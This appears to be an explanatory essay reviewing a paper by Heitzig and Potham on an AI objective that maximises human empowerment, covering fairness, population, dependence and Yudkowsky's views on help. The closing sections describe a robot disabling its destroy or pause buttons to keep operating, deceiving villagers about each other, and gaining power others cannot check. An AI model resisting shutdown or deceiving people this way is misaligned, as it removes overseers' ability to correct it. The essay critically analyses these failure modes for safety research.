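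The paper proves that protecting one person's last choice against gains to *k* others requires ξ to be at least log₂(*k* + 1), or about 33 in a world of eight billion people. At that value, the robot would cut everyone else on Earth from 100 options to 3 if that raised a single person's X from 1 to 1.01. A smaller ξ avoids this absurd result, but then enough gains to other people can justify taking someone's last choice away. The paper acknowledges that its aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defends it on the grounds that individuals have certain minimal rights. One could instead protect such rights with a separate rule.

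The formula also handles changes in population badly. Everyone on the list adds something to a sum that the robot tries to keep small. If people joined the list at birth and left it at death, every birth would count as a loss and every death as a gain. Designers could avoid this by fixing the list in advance and keeping the dead on it as people with no choices, but nobody can list everyone who will ever be born. The paper acknowledges that problems of population ethics are likely to arise.

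### Wishes that can't all come true

People can also want opposite things. Suppose Ann and Ben share a village hall, and on any evening each might want it loud or quiet. If Ann always decides, she can attain either goal for certain, so her X is 2. Ben gets what he wants half the time, when Ann happens to agree, so his X is 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5. With ξ at 1, the sum is 2.5.

If they toss a coin each evening to see who decides, each gets the right result three times out of four. Each then has an X of 1.125, and the sum falls to 1.78. With a second hall, each would have an X of 2 and the sum would be 1. A robot with this objective can therefore find a fair compromise, and it has a reason to look for something better, such as a second hall.

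That is the best reply to the objection that one person's freedom always limits another's. But a second hall doesn't help if Ann wants quiet everywhere in the village, and some things people disagree about, such as whether to dam a river, can't be settled by building another. The objective also gives Ann's possible goal of silencing Ben the same weight as her goal of learning to read. Silencing him would lower the sum by reducing his options, but her power to do it would still add to the sum.

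Designers could leave such goals out or give them less weight. The paper suggests that a robot might learn which goals people are likely to have and weight them accordingly. At one extreme, the robot would treat all goals alike, and at the other it would only help people get what it thinks they want. Any weighting between the two makes this a restricted objective, which again raises the problem of deciding which goals are useful.

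### Options people don't know about or want

Exact empowerment counts the rooms behind an unlocked door even if the person doesn't know it is unlocked. Heitzig and Potham instead calculate her chances from a model of how she actually behaves. If the model predicts that she will never try the door, the rooms add little, so the robot has a reason to tell her about them. This is an advantage over measures that assume people always act perfectly, but it depends on an accurate model of her behaviour.

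The same model limits how many options the robot offers. Suppose a diner wants one particular dish but is more likely to order the wrong one when the menu is longer. The paper shows that if the robot values each dish by the square of her chance of getting it when she wants it, it will offer about e^β − 1 dishes, where β measures how reliably she picks what she wants. When β is 3, that is about 19 dishes. With 19 dishes, she would get the one she wanted only about 53% of the time, compared with 83% from a menu of five. The robot still offers 19 because the longer menu gives her some chance at many more goals, though a diner who wants only one dish would surely prefer the shorter menu.

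A person may want to give up options, for example by selling her house to join a monastery. A robot that only protected her options would try to prevent this. Heitzig and Potham's robot might ask her to confirm the decision, since it may be a mistake and can't be reversed, but it would eventually obey, because otherwise she couldn't join. In their example, she gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. With no confirmation, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89. Confirming once raises it to 0.96, and confirming a second time lowers it very slightly.

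### Help that leaves people nothing to do

In his essay *Free to Optimize*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes two ways that help can weaken people. The helper may control the result so closely that it no longer depends on what the person does. Or the person may trust the help so much that they stop trying, as some children with a $100 million trust fund do.

To illustrate the first problem, he imagines an extremely powerful AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 if left alone, so it gives you $250. On one view, you made 99.975% of the money yourself. On another, your work made no difference, because if you were going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole million.

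| The AI's policy | If you work | If you do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No help | $999,750 | $0 |
| Make up the difference to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Give everyone $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |

Yudkowsky's second view is that the third policy interferes less than the second, even though it gives you far more money, because every dollar you earn is still an extra dollar. An objective based on human empowerment ranks the two policies the same way. Under the second policy, you end up with the same amount of money whether or not you work, so your empowerment over that amount is zero, compared with 1 bit under the third.

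This is a reason to empower people instead of giving them what they want, but the measure can fail to detect the problem. Once the AI has handed over the $250 and left, you would have only $250 if you stopped working. A calculation starting at that moment would show you as having full control, even though the AI had already chosen the result.

People whose choices still matter can also trust the system's help too much. Suppose a driver can reach 100 places with a navigation app, but has never learned the roads and could reach only 10 if it failed. With an app that made her learn the roads, she could reach only 90 places while it worked, but 40 if it failed. If the designer averages the number of places, teaching her is better only if the chance of failure is above 25%. If the designer averages the reciprocals and prefers the lower average, as in Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ at 1, teaching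 her is better once the chance is above about 1.5%. Heitzig and Potham suggest making a robot assume a small probability that it will break down or turn against people, so that it has a reason to reduce their dependence on it.

Yudkowsky suggests helping people by improving the rules of the world and then leaving them alone. People know that gravity doesn't adjust to their needs, so they learn how it works and use it, rather than praying for it to spare an aeroplane. He sees a similar purpose in courts following precedent, which lets people plan their lives around how a judge will rule. Heitzig and Potham similarly expect their robot to bind itself to predictable responses, because people can attain more goals when they know what it will do.

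One commenter on the essay doubts that better rules would be simple. A rule such as "nobody gets hurt by accident" uses ideas that are easy for people to understand but very complicated to describe in physical terms, so enforcing it might take something with a mind. People would then live under the control of a powerful intelligence again and have to predict what it would do.

### Who can switch it off?

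A robot that believes it gives people more options has a reason to stay in operation, and the more helpful it believes it is, the stronger that reason becomes. *A Fair Objective* analyses a robot that can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most parameter values, the robot keeps the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently take away its help. It may also disable the pause button if it thinks that people would press it often or would lose a great deal of power without the robot's help.

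Heitzig and Potham list other side effects. A robot doing research might make discoveries that only it can understand, and so gain more power than the people it reports to. It might also deceive people about one another. For example, villagers might hoard food if they expect their neighbours to, and the robot could increase everyone's options by convincing each villager that the others won't. A penalty for letting people hold false beliefs about each other might prevent this.

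The paper argues that it isn't clear these things are undesirable, because the robot would do them only when they increased human power as the objective measures it. But the measure might be wrong, and so might the robot's model of the world. The paper acknowledges that the measure probably misses some important aspects of power, so it has the robot favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one. That makes the robot less likely to take an error to an extreme, but it doesn't restore the destroy button, which people would need most if the robot were wrong about how much it was helping them.
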